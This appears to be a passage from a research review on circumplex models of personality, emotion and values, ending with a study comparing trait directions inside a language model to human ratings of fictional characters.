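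Their first data set, which Wiggins and colleagues had published in 1981, came from 132 people. All three models fitted acceptably, and none fitted significantly better than another. The second came from 401 students who completed the revised adjective scales. The ideal model left an average error of 0.31 in these students' correlations, three times the limit that Gaines and colleagues had set. The quasi-circumplex model reduced this error to 0.10, and dropping the circular pattern did not significantly improve the fit beyond that.

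Much of the ideal model's failure seems to come from imperfect measurement rather than a non-circular pattern. The model assumed that the dominance scale measures dominance perfectly, so its correlation with the submissiveness scale should be −1. It was −0.64, and no questionnaire with eight items per scale would reach −1. In the quasi-circumplex model, the scales halfway between the axes had 0.68 to 0.77 times the weight of the scales on the axes, close to the 0.71 that a perfect circle requires. The estimated pattern is therefore close to a circle, but a smaller one than the ideal model assumed.

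The order of the correlations supports this reading. In Gaines and colleagues' table for the 401 students, neighbouring octants correlate between 0.33 and 0.63, octants 90 degrees apart between −0.13 and 0.22, those 135 degrees apart between −0.43 and −0.18, and opposites between −0.76 and −0.64. These ranges don't overlap, so all 288 predictions about circular order hold and the correspondence index is exactly 1, even though Gaines and colleagues rejected the ideal circle based on the same data.

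Michael Gurtman and Aaron Pincus replied in 2000 that Gaines and colleagues had used the wrong kind of model. Using Browne's method, they found that Wiggins's scales were equally far from the centre but unevenly spaced, and judged the unevenness too small to matter in practice. *Anankastia or Psychoticism?* reports that the lenient RMSEA limit of 0.13, which Locke used for the workplace questionnaire, also came from Gurtman and Pincus. In Acton and Revelle's two larger samples, the RMSEA of the strict circle for the adjective scales exceeds even that limit, at 0.163 and 0.142. Yik describes the support for these scales as mixed.

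The choice of model can change what a study finds. Gaines and colleagues also asked 113 of the students how much they trusted their romantic or other close partner. Warmth predicted trust whether the analysis assumed an ideal circle or a quasi-circumplex, but dominance predicted it only with the quasi-circumplex. The sample is small and the correlations behind the result are weak (the largest between any octant and any part of trust is 0.29 in size).

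### Problems and the general factor of distress

The Inventory of Interpersonal Problems provides a partly independent test of the circle, because Leonard Horowitz and colleagues did not write it with the circle in mind. They turned the complaints that outpatients brought to psychotherapy into 127 items, such as "It is hard for me to trust other people". In 1990 Alden, Wiggins and Pincus gave the items to undergraduates, found that the two main components were dominance and friendliness, and chose eight items for each octant.

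These scales contain a strong general factor. People in the German sample who reported one kind of problem tended to report the others too. Weide and colleagues found that no pair of scales correlated negatively in this sample, not even opposites such as being cold and being overly nurturing. They call the shared factor distress, and every scale depended on it substantially, with loadings between 0.50 and 0.74 in their more flexible model.

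Some earlier researchers treated this factor as a habit of answering, such as agreeing with whatever an item says, and removed it by deviation scoring. The German results suggest that it has real content. Distress scores correlated at 0.57 with neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, but at only 0.02 with grandiose narcissism, which the study measured with statements like "I am an extraordinary person". A habit of agreeing would have raised the narcissism scores as well.

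Distress doesn't explain why the strict circle fits poorly, since Browne's model already has a term for a general factor. The spacing does. When Weide and colleagues let the angles vary and fixed the overly nurturant scale at 0 degrees, they found the following positions:

| Scale | Ideal angle | Estimated angle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overly nurturant | 0° | 0° |
| Intrusive | 45° | 63° |
| Domineering | 90° | 137° |
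| Vindictive | 135° | 176° |
| Cold | 180° | 208° |
| Socially avoidant | 225° | 244° |
| Non-assertive | 270° | 303° |
| Exploitable | 315° | 335° |

The scales are in the right order, but the gaps between them range from 25 to 74 degrees. The domineering scale falls almost exactly where the theory places the vindictive one. Some of this error comes from fixing the first scale at zero, which puts every other scale too far round. Turning the circle back by 26 degrees cuts the typical error from 29 degrees to 14. The domineering scale would still be at 111 degrees instead of 90, which makes it partly cold. That is plausible for a questionnaire about problems, since people seldom complain about someone who takes charge kindly.

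The wording of the items may also distort the circle. Saucier et al. (2001), in *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex*, wrote scales that describe behaviour without praising or criticising it, and found that adjective scales for the octants could meet even very strict circumplex conditions. Self-ratings also agreed better with peer ratings when the words were neutral. However, the new scales covered somewhat broader traits than the interpersonal circle does, so this result doesn't show that removing the evaluation from Wiggins's octants would make them evenly spaced.

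### The free version, and the problem of selected items

Wiggins's questionnaire contains adjectives that many people don't know, such as "boastless" and "ironhearted". *A Brief Assessment of the Interpersonal Circumplex* (Markey and Markey, 2009) replaced them with 32 plain phrases, such as "Love large parties" and "Have a sharp tongue". The phrases come from the International Personality Item Pool, a free public collection, and take about two minutes to answer.

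Markey and Markey started with 501 Oregon adults' answers to 1,956 items. For each octant, they picked 20 to 35 items that seemed to match its definition, then used half of the sample to find the four that lay closest to the octant's theoretical position. The correspondence index was 0.99 in both halves of the sample, 0.97 among 274 students, and 0.92 among 100 other people, whose data matched 276 of the 288 predictions.

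Markey and Markey did not test for equal spacing or equal radius, but their correlations suggest that the spacing is also uneven here. The correlations between neighbouring scales, which would all be equal in an even circle, ranged from 0.22 to 0.54 in the first half of the Oregon sample and from 0.17 to 0.54 in the second. The lowest correlation in both halves was between the submissive and warm-submissive scales, so the unevenness is unlikely to be due to chance alone. However, each scale has only four items, so some scales may be less reliable than others, which would also lower their correlations.

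The objection to Wiggins's and Locke's selected items applies here too. Alden and colleagues kept 64 of their 127 items, and Markey and Markey kept 32 of 1,956, so the high correspondence indices don't show how the discarded items were arranged.

The Checklist gives some idea of what happens without such selection, because it was designed with a circle in mind but its items were not chosen for their statistical fit to one. It was the least evenly spaced of the questionnaires that Acton and Revelle tested. Its gap test value was 0.32, above the limit of 0.14, while the adjective and problem scales had values of 0.01 to 0.07. The Inventory of Interpersonal Goals also failed, at 0.16, even though its items had been selected by plotting them. Selection therefore helps make the spacing even but doesn't guarantee it.

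Item selection doesn't fully explain the circle. An item writer can only fill the space between two axes if suitable items exist, and Markey and Markey found at least four for every octant. Traits such as arrogance (dominant and cold) and gregariousness (dominant and warm) therefore blend the two dimensions, which is necessary for a circle and incompatible with perfect simple structure. The two axes also appeared in the outpatients' complaints before anyone selected items for circular fit. The even distribution of traits around those axes depends most on item selection.

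### What an approximate circle can predict

Defenders of the circle mostly use it as a map on which to place other measures, so they don't need it to be exact. A researcher correlates a new measure with warmth and with dominance, treats the two correlations as the coordinates of a point, and calculates the point's angle. Its distance from the centre shows how strongly the measure relates to interpersonal behaviour. Wiggins and Ross Broughton placed 172 personality scales this way in 1991. Researchers still use this method. *Interpersonal Problems and the Alternative Model of Personality Disorders*, for instance, relates measures of personality disorder to the eight problem scales.

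The positions of traits on the circle agree fairly well across questionnaires and countries. Markey and Markey placed extraversion at 43 degrees and agreeableness at 317 degrees. Although Weide and colleagues used German speakers and a questionnaire about problems, their correlations for simple sum scores imply similar positions of about 55 and 308 degrees. In the German sample, grandiose narcissism correlated at 0.53 with dominance and −0.13 with warmth, so it lies slightly on the cold side of pure dominance.

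This is good evidence that the plane is useful, but weak evidence for a circle. A researcher needs only a new measure's correlations with two axes to find its angle, so the method would work equally well if most traits lay near those axes and few lay between them. The method does require measuring warmth and dominance reliably, which combining all eight scales makes possible. Markey and Markey's individual octant scales had an average reliability of only about 0.64, but the warmth and dominance scores calculated from them reached about 0.85.

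### Does warmth invite warmth and dominance invite submission?

Interpersonal theory also predicts that people tend to match each other's warmth and to respond to dominance with submission and to submission with dominance. Robert Carson set out this principle, called complementarity, in 1969. On the circle, behaviour at angle *θ* should invite behaviour at −*θ*, its mirror image across the horizontal axis. For example, friendly advice (warm-dominant, 45°) invites grateful acceptance (warm-submissive, 315°), and a scornful order (cold-dominant, 135°) invites sullen compliance (cold-submissive, 225°).

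*Are We on the Same Wavelength?* (Sadler, Ethier and colleagues, 2009) tested this in 50 pairs, each a man and a woman who had not met before. Each pair had 20 minutes to agree on a stranger's personality from stories she had told about a set of pictures. Four trained observers then watched the last ten minutes on video and moved a joystick to show how friendly and how dominant one person was at each moment, while a computer recorded its position twice a second. The observers then watched the video again and rated the other person.

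Partners' friendliness rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.51, while their dominance moved in opposite directions, with an average correlation of −0.43. Each correlation had the predicted sign in 48 of the 50 pairs. Two slowly changing series can correlate by chance, so Sadler and colleagues also paired each woman with every man she had not talked to. The average correlations in these 2,450 artificial pairs were 0.03 for friendliness and 0.01 for dominance.

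The partners had also adjusted to each other before the ten minutes began. Although they were paired at random, their estimated starting levels correlated at 0.71 for friendliness and −0.71 for dominance.

How closely two people follow these rules depends partly on the pair and the situation. *Variance Decomposition of the Continuous Assessment of Interpersonal Dynamics (CAID) system* found that parents and teenagers in some families matched each other's warmth more closely in some situations than in others. The combination of family and situation accounted for 13.6% of the variation in moment-to-moment complementarity for warmth and 15.5% for dominance.

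The observers may have introduced error. In Sadler and colleagues' study, the same four people rated both partners, and someone who has just seen one partner take charge may find the other more submissive by contrast. In the parent–teenager study, differences between raters accounted for 22.6% of the variation in complementarity for moment-to-moment dominance, compared with 27.5% for differences between families.

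The rule for dominance also looks weaker when studies account for timing. In *Spontaneous interpersonal complementarity in the lab* (2022), 182 strangers held discussions in pairs while raters scored their behaviour every ten seconds. Both rules held within the same ten seconds. Over a delay, however, the dominance effect reversed, and one person's dominance tended to go with more dominance from the other. *Test of personality and complementarity in dyadic interactions using sequential analyses* also reports clear complementarity, along with an unexpected tendency for dominance to provoke dominance.

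Turn-taking could explain part of this. People usually look more dominant when talking than when listening, so two people who alternate will appear complementary at each moment even if neither is submitting to the other. If each then answers the other's assertion with one of their own, the delayed effect will have the opposite sign. Sadler and colleagues found their strongest correlations at no delay in about 80% of pairs, which fits turn-taking as well as it fits the idea that dominance invites submission. This objection doesn't apply to matching warmth, because two people can be friendly at the same time.

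Evidence that complementary pairs get on better is also mixed. In the 2022 discussions, people who complemented their partners more were better liked and seemed more socially competent. *Gender differences in interpersonal complementarity within roommate dyads* found that, among 60 pairs of roommates, those closer to perfect complementarity on dominance had more cohesive relationships. PsyPost's *Greater interpersonal complementarity during romantic conflict predicts enhanced relationship quality* (2023) describes a study in which couples discussing a conflict complemented each other on both dimensions, but only matching warmth was associated with greater satisfaction. *Affiliation and control in marital interaction* (2015) found complementarity in married couples but no link to how they felt or to the quality of the marriage.

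No meta-analysis of behaviour settles whether human interpersonal traits form a circle. In the closest one, which is about perception, Schauf et al. (2023) combined 64 studies with 17,561 people to test whether people who see others in a certain way are seen that way themselves. They found that the answer differs between traits like friendliness and traits like assertiveness.

### Circular order, an exact circle or two axes

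Complementarity supports the axes more directly than the circle, although it is sometimes taken as support for the circle. A perfect circumplex has no preferred axes, but complementarity singles out warmth and dominance, because people respond to warmth with warmth but to dominance with submission. If the axes were turned by 45 degrees, neither matching nor reversal would hold for either axis, since one person's warm dominance would invite the other's warm submission, which lies on the other axis. Warmth and dominance would therefore be natural axes for describing how people respond to each other even if traits were spread evenly around the circle. Sadler and colleagues' observers rated behaviour directly on those axes, so their results can't show whether traits fill the space between them.

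Circular order is the strongest claim the questionnaires support. It appears in student and community samples, with both adjectives and complaints as items, and in English and German. It also holds in people whose answers were not used to choose the items. The exact circumplex, which requires equal spacing, has much less support. Equal spacing fails even in questionnaires designed to produce it, and in the German data one octant falls close to where another should be.

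If the human circle applies to a language model, neighbouring traits should therefore correlate, but not necessarily at the ideal 0.71. Among the 401 students studied by Gaines and colleagues, warmth correlated at 0.49 with the warm-dominant scale and at 0.37 with the warm-submissive one. Imperfect measurement lowers both figures, but even in people the angles between traits have to be estimated from data.

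## Does the circle hold for the rest of personality, for emotions and for values?

Warmth and dominance describe how people treat one another, but not whether someone is organised, anxious or imaginative. To cover the whole of personality, most psychologists use the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *An introduction to the five-factor model and its applications* (1992) describes them as the basic dimensions of a hierarchy of traits. On the usual reading, the five are independent axes with simple structure, meaning that each narrower trait belongs to one of them, as tidiness belongs to conscientiousness and kindness to agreeableness.

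### Most trait words are blends

In *Integration of the Big Five and Circumplex Approaches to Trait Structure*, Hofstee, de Raad and Goldberg (1992) checked how well English trait words fit this reading. They used ratings from 320 college students who had described themselves with 587 adjectives. Of these students, 316 had also described someone they knew well and liked. The researchers left out exaggerations such as "overintelligent", which reduced the list to 540 adjectives.

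They calculated each word's correlations with the five factors, called loadings, and plotted the word in the plane of the two factors with the largest loadings. Five factors form ten pairs, so there are ten circles. A word counts as a pure marker of a factor if it lies within 15 degrees of that factor's axis, which means its largest loading is at least 3.73 times the next largest. "Extraverted", with loadings of 0.65 on extraversion and 0.09 on agreeableness, is pure. "Domineering", with loadings of 0.43 and −0.29, is a blend because it lies 34 degrees from the extraversion axis.

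Of the 456 words with at least one loading of 0.20 or more, only 67 were pure and the other 85% were blends. These figures depend on a strict definition of purity. Under a common rule of thumb that ignores loadings below 0.20, simple structure fits much better, because 259 of the words had only one loading that high and just 17 had three.

If traits pointed in every direction of a five-dimensional space equally often, only about 2.5% would be pure by the 15-degree rule, compared with 15% of the real words. English trait words therefore cluster around the five axes more than they would if they were spread evenly, though too loosely for simple structure. Part of the excess comes from the method, because Hofstee and colleagues positioned the axes with varimax, which searches for the rotation with the fewest middling loadings.

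In the same data, about 40% of negated words, such as "unaggressive", are not directly opposite their root words. "Aggressive" is pure extraversion, while "unaggressive" blends introversion with agreeableness. The discrepancies are mostly slight, but they are a reason not to assume that the direction for a trait is the exact reverse of the direction for its opposite.

### Which of the ten circles fill up

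The table counts the blended words that Hofstee and colleagues list for each plane. "Stability" is the opposite of neuroticism. The last column gives the share of words that combine two desirable qualities, like "generous" (agreeable and stable), or two undesirable ones, like "irritable". If the words were spread evenly around the circle, half would fall in this group.

| Plane | Blended words | Both desirable or both undesirable |
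| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness and stability | 79 | 82% |
| Extraversion and agreeableness | 68 | 56% |
| Extraversion and stability | 50 | 68% |
| Extraversion and conscientiousness | 45 | 51% |
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 41 | 88% |
| Extraversion and openness | 35 | 77% |
| Conscientiousness and stability | 29 | 93% |
| Conscientiousness and openness | 27 | 89% |
| Agreeableness and openness | 25 | 76% |
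| Stability and openness | 22 | 73% |

Gerard Saucier compared the planes in 1992 and found that the plane of agreeableness and stability was the most circular, the furthest from simple structure. In the table, that plane has the most blends, but four fifths of them lie along one diagonal, from pleasant and tolerant to selfish and cranky. The plane of extraversion and agreeableness, which contains the interpersonal circle, has slightly fewer blends but spreads them much more evenly. A plane can therefore lack simple structure, with many words between its axes, and still be a poor circle because most of those words fall in two of its four quarters.

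The three fullest planes are those that pair extraversion, agreeableness and stability with one another. Saucier proposed a sphere with these three factors as its axes, and Hofstee and colleagues call it a strong competitor to the interpersonal circle, because stability seems to play a part in status and power. Most planes that involve conscientiousness or openness have fewer blends and come closer to simple structure. Some regions are empty; for example, the lists contain no word for a person who is both agreeable and careless.

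Which circle looks full also depends on the language. In Dutch, as in English, agreeableness and stability formed the most complete circle. In German, the plane of extraversion and agreeableness had fewer words than the plane of agreeableness and conscientiousness or the plane of extraversion and openness. Hofstee and colleagues leave open whether the gaps reflect how people behave or only which combinations speakers have found worth naming.

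### Warmth and dominance as a rotation of two Big Five factors

The positions that Markey and Markey found for extraversion (43 degrees) and agreeableness (317 degrees) are almost exactly a quarter-turn apart and halfway between the interpersonal circle's own axes. If the angles were exactly 45 and 315 degrees, then

warmth = (extraversion + agreeableness)/√2

dominance = (extraversion − agreeableness)/√2

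With these formulas, "domineering" scores 0.10 on warmth and 0.51 on dominance, so it is almost pure dominance on the interpersonal axes, although it was a clear blend on the Big Five axes. The reverse happens to "extraverted", which was pure on the Big Five axes and now scores 0.52 on warmth and 0.40 on dominance. Changing the axes alters these scores without moving either word relative to any other word.

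McCrae and Costa (1989), in *The structure of interpersonal traits*, confirmed the link in 315 adults. They analysed self-ratings on Wiggins's adjectives together with Big Five ratings by the participants, their peers and their spouses. They concluded that extraversion and agreeableness define the interpersonal circle, and that its circular order was not an artefact of response habits or of people's ideas about which traits go together. The ratings from other people matter because a circle produced only by how people fill in questionnaires about themselves should not appear in their spouses' ratings.

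A finer division of the two factors also fits the circle. *Unifying the aspects of the big five, the interpersonal circumplex* (2013) splits extraversion into assertiveness and enthusiasm, and agreeableness into compassion and politeness. In three samples of 294 to 469 people, these four traits matched octants of the circle, and measures of affiliation, the wish for close and friendly contact, fell between enthusiasm and compassion.

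"Warmth" can therefore mean two things. As an axis of the circle, it is an equal mix of extraversion and agreeableness. In Hofstee and colleagues' data, however, the adjective "warm" is a pure marker of agreeableness, so the formulas would put it in the warm-submissive octant. The rotation is only approximate and one word is weak evidence, but anyone measuring or adjusting warmth needs to say which one they mean.

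The plane of the interpersonal circle is also tilted slightly toward emotional stability. When Trapnell and Wiggins extended the adjective scales to cover the Big Five in 1990, "self-confident" loaded 0.53 on dominance, its intended factor, and 0.42 on stability, while "self-assured" loaded 0.48 and 0.45. Both words lie about 40 degrees outside the plane, so part of what the questionnaire measures as dominance is a lack of anxiety.

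### Is the choice of axes a convention?

If both pairs of axes describe the same plane, is either more real? Louis Thurstone, who developed factor analysis with several factors, ran into this problem early on. Pettersson (2023) explains in *Opportunities of measuring hierarchical models of psychopathology* that the factors can point anywhere within the space they span and still reproduce the data equally well. He compares them to latitude and longitude, which would be just as precise for navigation if someone rotated them. Thurstone invented simple structure to choose among the possible positions, turning the axes until they ran through clusters.

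Pettersson shows the consequences with psychiatric diagnoses of 414,595 young Swedish men. Two factors fitted eight diagnoses well. Pettersson first turned the axes towards simple structure, so that one factor covered inward distress, such as depression and anxiety, and the other covered outward problems, such as drug abuse and attention deficits. Depression loaded 0.88 on the first factor and 0.26 on the second. Pettersson then turned the axes so that the first captured what all the diagnoses had in common and the second contrasted inward with outward problems. Depression's loadings became 0.81 and 0.44, which are (0.88 + 0.26)/√2 and (0.88 − 0.26)/√2. The same 45-degree turn converts extraversion and agreeableness into warmth and dominance.

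Rotating the factors changed what each one appeared to predict. Later use of antidepressants correlated at 0.43 and 0.16 with the first pair of factors, and at 0.41 and 0.18 with the second, though either pair as a whole accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Researchers lose nothing by rotating the axes if they use both, but they do if they use only one, because "more of factor one" means something different in each pair. The same applies to a control that moves a single trait.

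Turkheimer, Ford and Oltmanns take the argument furthest in *Regional analysis of self-reported personality disorder criteria* (2008). They mapped 78 symptoms of personality disorder and argued that researchers should study the map itself, region by region, because axes rotated to simple structure are only one of many ways to describe it. *The Big Five Personality Traits Are Composites Rather Than Common Causes* reaches a compatible conclusion. It argues that the Big Five do not correspond to five biological, environmental or mental entities, and that the items in a questionnaire affect one another directly. If so, no underlying cause determines where an axis should go.

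The case for simple structure is that trait words cluster near the Big Five axes, about six times as often as an even spread would predict. Goldberg found that the factors hardly moved when he allowed them to correlate, which suggests that the clusters determine where the factors lie. The five factors also recur across languages and types of questionnaire, which we wouldn't expect of axes at arbitrary angles. Pettersson himself grants that simple-structure factors tend to be intuitive to interpret.

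But the clusters fix the axes only roughly. Even the names of the factors don't lie exactly on the axes. "Agreeable" blends agreeableness with introversion, and "conscientious" blends conscientiousness with agreeableness. Hofstee and colleagues found that, of 25 labels from an influential 1963 set of Big Five markers, six were pure and five loaded most strongly on a factor other than the intended one. Researchers also disagreed about the factors, so *Clarification of the five-factor model with the Abridged Big Five Dimensional Circumplex* (Johnson and Ostendorf, 1993) used the ten circles to sort out four competing versions. The most defensible position is that the Big Five axes are better than random ones but not precise enough to settle where a blended trait belongs.

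### Big Five scales correlate

Varimax makes the factors uncorrelated by definition, but the questionnaire scales that measure them usually do correlate. Trapnell and Wiggins were surprised to find several moderate correlations between their Big Five scales. Hofstee and colleagues considered this typical and attributed it to a shortage of pure markers. They found 11 for high conscientiousness and only one for high stability, so a scale long enough to be reliable has to include blends. Most blends combine two desirable or two undesirable qualities, which tilts the scales towards one another. If two scales that should be at right angles each lean only 10 degrees towards the other, the angle between them shrinks to 70 degrees and the correlation rises to 0.34.

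The size of the correlations depends on what the questionnaire asks. *Development and validation of an instrument to measure personality in adolescence* reports a 190-item inventory with six factors, closely related to the Big Five, in which no correlation between factors exceeded 0.27 in absolute value. Correlations are much higher in inventories of maladaptive traits. Pettersson cites a study of 302 people who said they had received treatment for mental health problems, in which scales meant to measure different maladaptive traits correlated at 0.55 on average.

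Evaluation probably explains much of the difference. In self-reports of problems, Pettersson found that "gullible" correlated positively with "paranoid", and "lazy" with "workaholic". The words in each pair have opposed meanings and share only that they are undesirable. The pattern also appears when people are rated by others. In *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor*, several observers rated the same people on 100 items. Even after averaging over the observers, the main component ran from "social poise" at one end to "fearful" and "anxious" at the other.

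Peabody and Goldberg gave evaluation its own axis in 1989. They used only the three largest factors (extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness) and rotated the space so that desirability ran vertically. Few traits are neutral, so they dropped the middle band, which left a circle of virtues above and a circle of vices below. According to Hofstee and colleagues, this model explains why blends of a good and a bad quality are rare, but it represents those that exist poorly. These include the contrast between dominant and submissive, which is one of the two axes of the interpersonal circle.

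Because the Big Five scales correlate, some psychologists look for a simpler structure of broader "metatraits" above them. The strict test of a circle of metatraits in *Anankastia or Psychoticism?* gave an RMSEA of 0.089 in one sample and 0.097 in another. Both values exceed the usual limit, but they are about as good as the best result for the interpersonal questionnaires, 0.092.

Other supposed circles don't fit in a plane. John Holland described each of the six types in his hexagon of vocational interests with a list of adjectives, which Hofstee and colleagues looked up in their ten circles. The social type was pure agreeableness, the enterprising type extraversion, the conventional type conscientiousness with some introversion, and the artistic type mainly openness with low conscientiousness. The adjectives clearly cover four of the Big Five, and a flat hexagon can't represent four independent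 dimensions without distorting them.

### Warmth and competence

When people form impressions of others, a different second dimension often appears beside warmth. Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan (*A multidimensional approach to the structure of personality impressions*, 1968) asked students to sort trait words into groups, each describing a person they knew. The researchers then made a map that placed words close together if students often put them in the same group. One direction ran from socially good to socially bad traits, and another from intellectually good to intellectually bad ones.

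Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, call the two dimensions warmth and competence. They argue that people first want to know whether someone means well and then whether that person can act on their intentions. People envy those who seem competent but cold and pity those who seem warm but incompetent.

Competence lies far from dominance in the Big Five space, though the two are easy to confuse because both suggest power. In Hofstee and colleagues' lists, "dominant" falls between extraversion and disagreeableness, while "efficient" is pure conscientiousness and "intelligent" blends openness with stability. Words for competence lie almost entirely outside the plane of the interpersonal circle.

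The two planes also relate differently to evaluation. Warmth and competence each have a good end and a bad end, so a good general impression of someone raises both. Fiske and colleagues note that judgements of individuals on the two usually correlate positively. For social groups, the correlation is often negative. Dominance has no fixed value, as "forceful" and "bossy" describe much the same behaviour but "forceful" is more approving. A two-dimensional plot of traits with warmth on one axis may show either plane. A researcher can tell which by checking whether the other axis separates "bossy" from "timid" or "clever" from "stupid".

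### Emotions

The circle is at least as popular in research on emotion. James Russell's *A circumplex model of affect* (1980) arranges feelings by valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from sleepy to activated. Excitement is pleasant with high arousal, distress is unpleasant with high arousal, depression is unpleasant with low arousal, and relaxation is pleasant with low arousal. Excitement and depression are therefore opposites, as are distress and relaxation.

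Remington, Fabrigar and Visser (2000), in *Reexamining the circumplex model of affect*, tested the claim more strictly than a plot can by fitting Browne's model to 47 correlation tables from published studies. The fit was usually acceptable, and opposite feelings usually had strong negative correlations. But both results varied considerably across data sets, and even in the best ones, some feelings were not in their predicted positions. The findings resemble those for interpersonal traits, with good support for a circle of some kind and much less for exact positions.

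Another criticism is about the circle's two axes, valence and arousal. Bosch, Fanfarillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sense-Making phase transition framework for Affect*, review evidence that arousal tends to rise as a feeling becomes more intense, whether pleasant or unpleasant. A graph of arousal against valence then looks like a V, often with one arm steeper than the other. They add that even the circle's original proponents have come to question it, especially for clinical use, where the two axes do not appear to be independent.

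A V-shaped relation may not show up in a correlation. Suppose valence is spread evenly from −1 to 1 and arousal equals its distance from zero. Arousal then depends entirely on valence, yet their correlation is exactly 0, because the rising arm of the V cancels the falling one. If unpleasant feelings are twice as arousing as equally intense pleasant ones, the correlation becomes −0.55. Two studies of the same feelings could therefore disagree about whether the axes are independent, depending on which events their participants had experienced.

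The V is compatible with the circle as an arrangement of emotion words. It describes which combinations of valence and arousal occur. Low-arousal feelings that are intensely pleasant or unpleasant would be rare, but that need not change the angles between the words. Mixed feelings are a more direct problem for the circle. If someone can be pleased and upset at the same time, pleasant and unpleasant are two separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one axis. Bosch and colleagues note that some researchers take this view.

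Their own theory allows for both the V and mixed feelings. It represents the evaluation of a sensation as a landscape in which each valley's position gives the valence and its depth gives the arousal. In the simplest symmetrical case, valleys further from neutral are also deeper, so arousal rises on both sides of neutral. A single mechanism could therefore link valence and arousal, but this isn't independent evidence that one does, because the theory defines arousal as depth.

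### Values

Shalom Schwartz proposed the best-known circle of values in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992). The circle contains ten values, including power, achievement, stimulation, benevolence, tradition and security. Values lie opposite each other when their goals conflict. Stimulation is opposite tradition because seeking novelty gets in the way of preserving customs, and power is opposite benevolence because pursuing status gets in the way of caring for others. One axis contrasts openness to change with conservation, and the other contrasts self-enhancement with concern for others.

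Schwartz did not claim an exact circle. He put tradition and conformity in the same sector, with tradition further out, which breaks the rule that all values lie equally far from the centre. Early support came mainly from maps on which researchers drew the boundaries between values, a more careful version of judging by eye. Formal tests have given the circle less support. Perrinjaquet, Furrer and colleagues (2007), in *A test of the quasi-circumplex structure of human values*, fitted circular models to questionnaire data and found little support for even a quasi-circumplex.

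The usual scoring also favours the theory. Schwartz recommends deviation scoring because some people rate everything as important. That makes sense for learning a person's priorities, but it can make values look opposed even when their goals don't conflict.

Another circle of values comes from experiments in which people divide money between themselves and someone else. Griesinger and Livingston described it in 1973. A person at angle *θ* tries to maximise

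(own profit) × cos *θ* + (the other's profit) × sin *θ*

Someone at 0 degrees cares only about their own profit. Someone at 45 degrees is cooperative and wants the largest total, while someone at −45 degrees is competitive and wants the largest lead over the other person. All 360 degrees are mathematically possible, but Hofstee and colleagues report that real participants tend to fall between cooperation and competition, a quarter of the circle. Martyrs, who want to lose while the other gains, and people who want both to lose are too rare to fill the rest. Wiggins saw a basic correspondence between this circle and the interpersonal one. That is hard to accept, because the nearly empty regions of the money circle would have to match interpersonal styles as ordinary as being aloof or unassuming.

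### Which domains are circular, and how strictly

The evidence for a circle is strongest for emotion words and interpersonal traits. Both fill the space between the axes, their opposites mostly exclude each other, and formal circular models often fit them acceptably if uneven spacing is allowed. The circular order of values is a plausible theory of which goals conflict, but stricter tests support it less.

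Personality as a whole needs about five dimensions, so it does not fit on a circle. Blends are common among extraversion, agreeableness and stability and rarer elsewhere, and a general factor of desirability pulls most of them to one side. Predictions based on angles still work for any two traits, because the cosine rule holds in any number of dimensions. But a circumplex also requires that two coordinates be enough to find the angle, which is true only for traits that share a plane. A person's position on the interpersonal circle may capture how warm, bossy or deferential they are, but it reveals little about how careful or imaginative they are.

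## How are character traits arranged inside language models?

The circle describes how people treat one another but not the rest of their personality. To see whether language models are similar, a researcher can extract directions for many traits and compare the angles between them. In the largest such comparison, Geng and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct relates traits to one another much as people do. Two dimensions account for most of the arrangement of these traits, but nobody has checked whether the traits form a circle within those dimensions. Other researchers report that traits are nearly independent, though mostly for traits that psychologists had chosen to be independent.

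### Comparing 385 traits with human impressions

The human data come from the Statistical "Which Character" Personality Quiz, a website where volunteers rate fictional characters on scales such as cowardly–brave. By November 2023, 3.4 million people had given 77.4 million ratings of 2,125 characters on 499 scales. Geng and colleagues kept 385 of these scales. They dropped those about things like appearance or occupation, those on which too few characters scored very high or very low, and those for which the model produced too few usable answers.

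For each pair of scales, they calculated two correlations. The first was between people's average ratings across 2,000 characters, which shows, for instance, whether characters who seem brave also tend to seem kind. The second was between the model's two trait directions, and was practically identical to their cosine. The 385 scales form 73,920 pairs, so this gives two lists of that length. The Mantel correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. It would be 1 if the model's directions were related to each other exactly as human impressions are, and about 0 if the two sets of relationships were unrelated.

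The correlation was 0.765. The usual significance test doesn't apply because each scale appears in 384 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. The researchers instead shuffled the labels on the model's scales 10,000 times. The shuffled correlations centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.0037, and none came near 0.765.

A model could score well just by recognising synonyms, so Geng and colleagues linked all scales whose human ratings correlated at 0.8 or more in absolute value and excluded every pair connected by these links, directly or through other scales. The Mantel correlation over the remaining 58,623 pairs was 0.708. The agreement also holds for most individual scales. For each scale, they correlated its 384 relations in the model with the same relations in the human data, and the median correlation was 0.80. Empath–psychopath had the highest correlation, at 0.92. The lowest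 correlations were for scales that hardly apply to most characters, such as Coke–Pepsi (0.10) and activist–nonpartisan (−0.14).

Some of the agreement may come from the prompts. They named both a trait and a character whom people had rated as an extreme example of it, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning". Each of the 385 scales had ten characters, but there were only 877 different characters in total. Traits that people see in the same characters will therefore often share characters in the prompts, which could make their directions more similar. Geng and colleagues write that nothing in the procedure explicitly encourages the human structure, but the characters were chosen using human ratings, which does introduce some of that structure.

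On the 220 scales that worked with every kind of prompt, the Mantel correlation was 0.775 with traits and characters and 0.635 with traits alone, so most of the agreement doesn't depend on the characters. With the simpler prompts, the model often declined to act out the worse end of a morally loaded scale. On 18 of 54 such scales, it gave too few usable answers for that end.

The directions also carry over to text the model didn't write. The researchers fed it lines spoken by 256 characters who had not appeared in the prompts and measured how far its activations pointed along each trait direction. The profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with human ratings over all 385 scales, and the correlation was positive for 95% of the characters. The failures mostly involved characters who talk differently from how they behave. For example, Little John's blunt lines in *Robin Hood* made him look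 cold, although people rate him as warm.

### Two large dimensions and many small ones

The first principal component of the 385 directions explains 37% of the variance, the second 22%, and the third less than 10%. Scales that load strongly on the first include knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy, vague–precise and factual–exaggerating, so Geng and colleagues read it as intellectual competence. The second includes warm–cold, friendly–unfriendly, forgiving–vengeful and sunny–gloomy, and they call it social warmth. Rosenberg and colleagues found the same two dimensions in 1968 when students sorted trait words.

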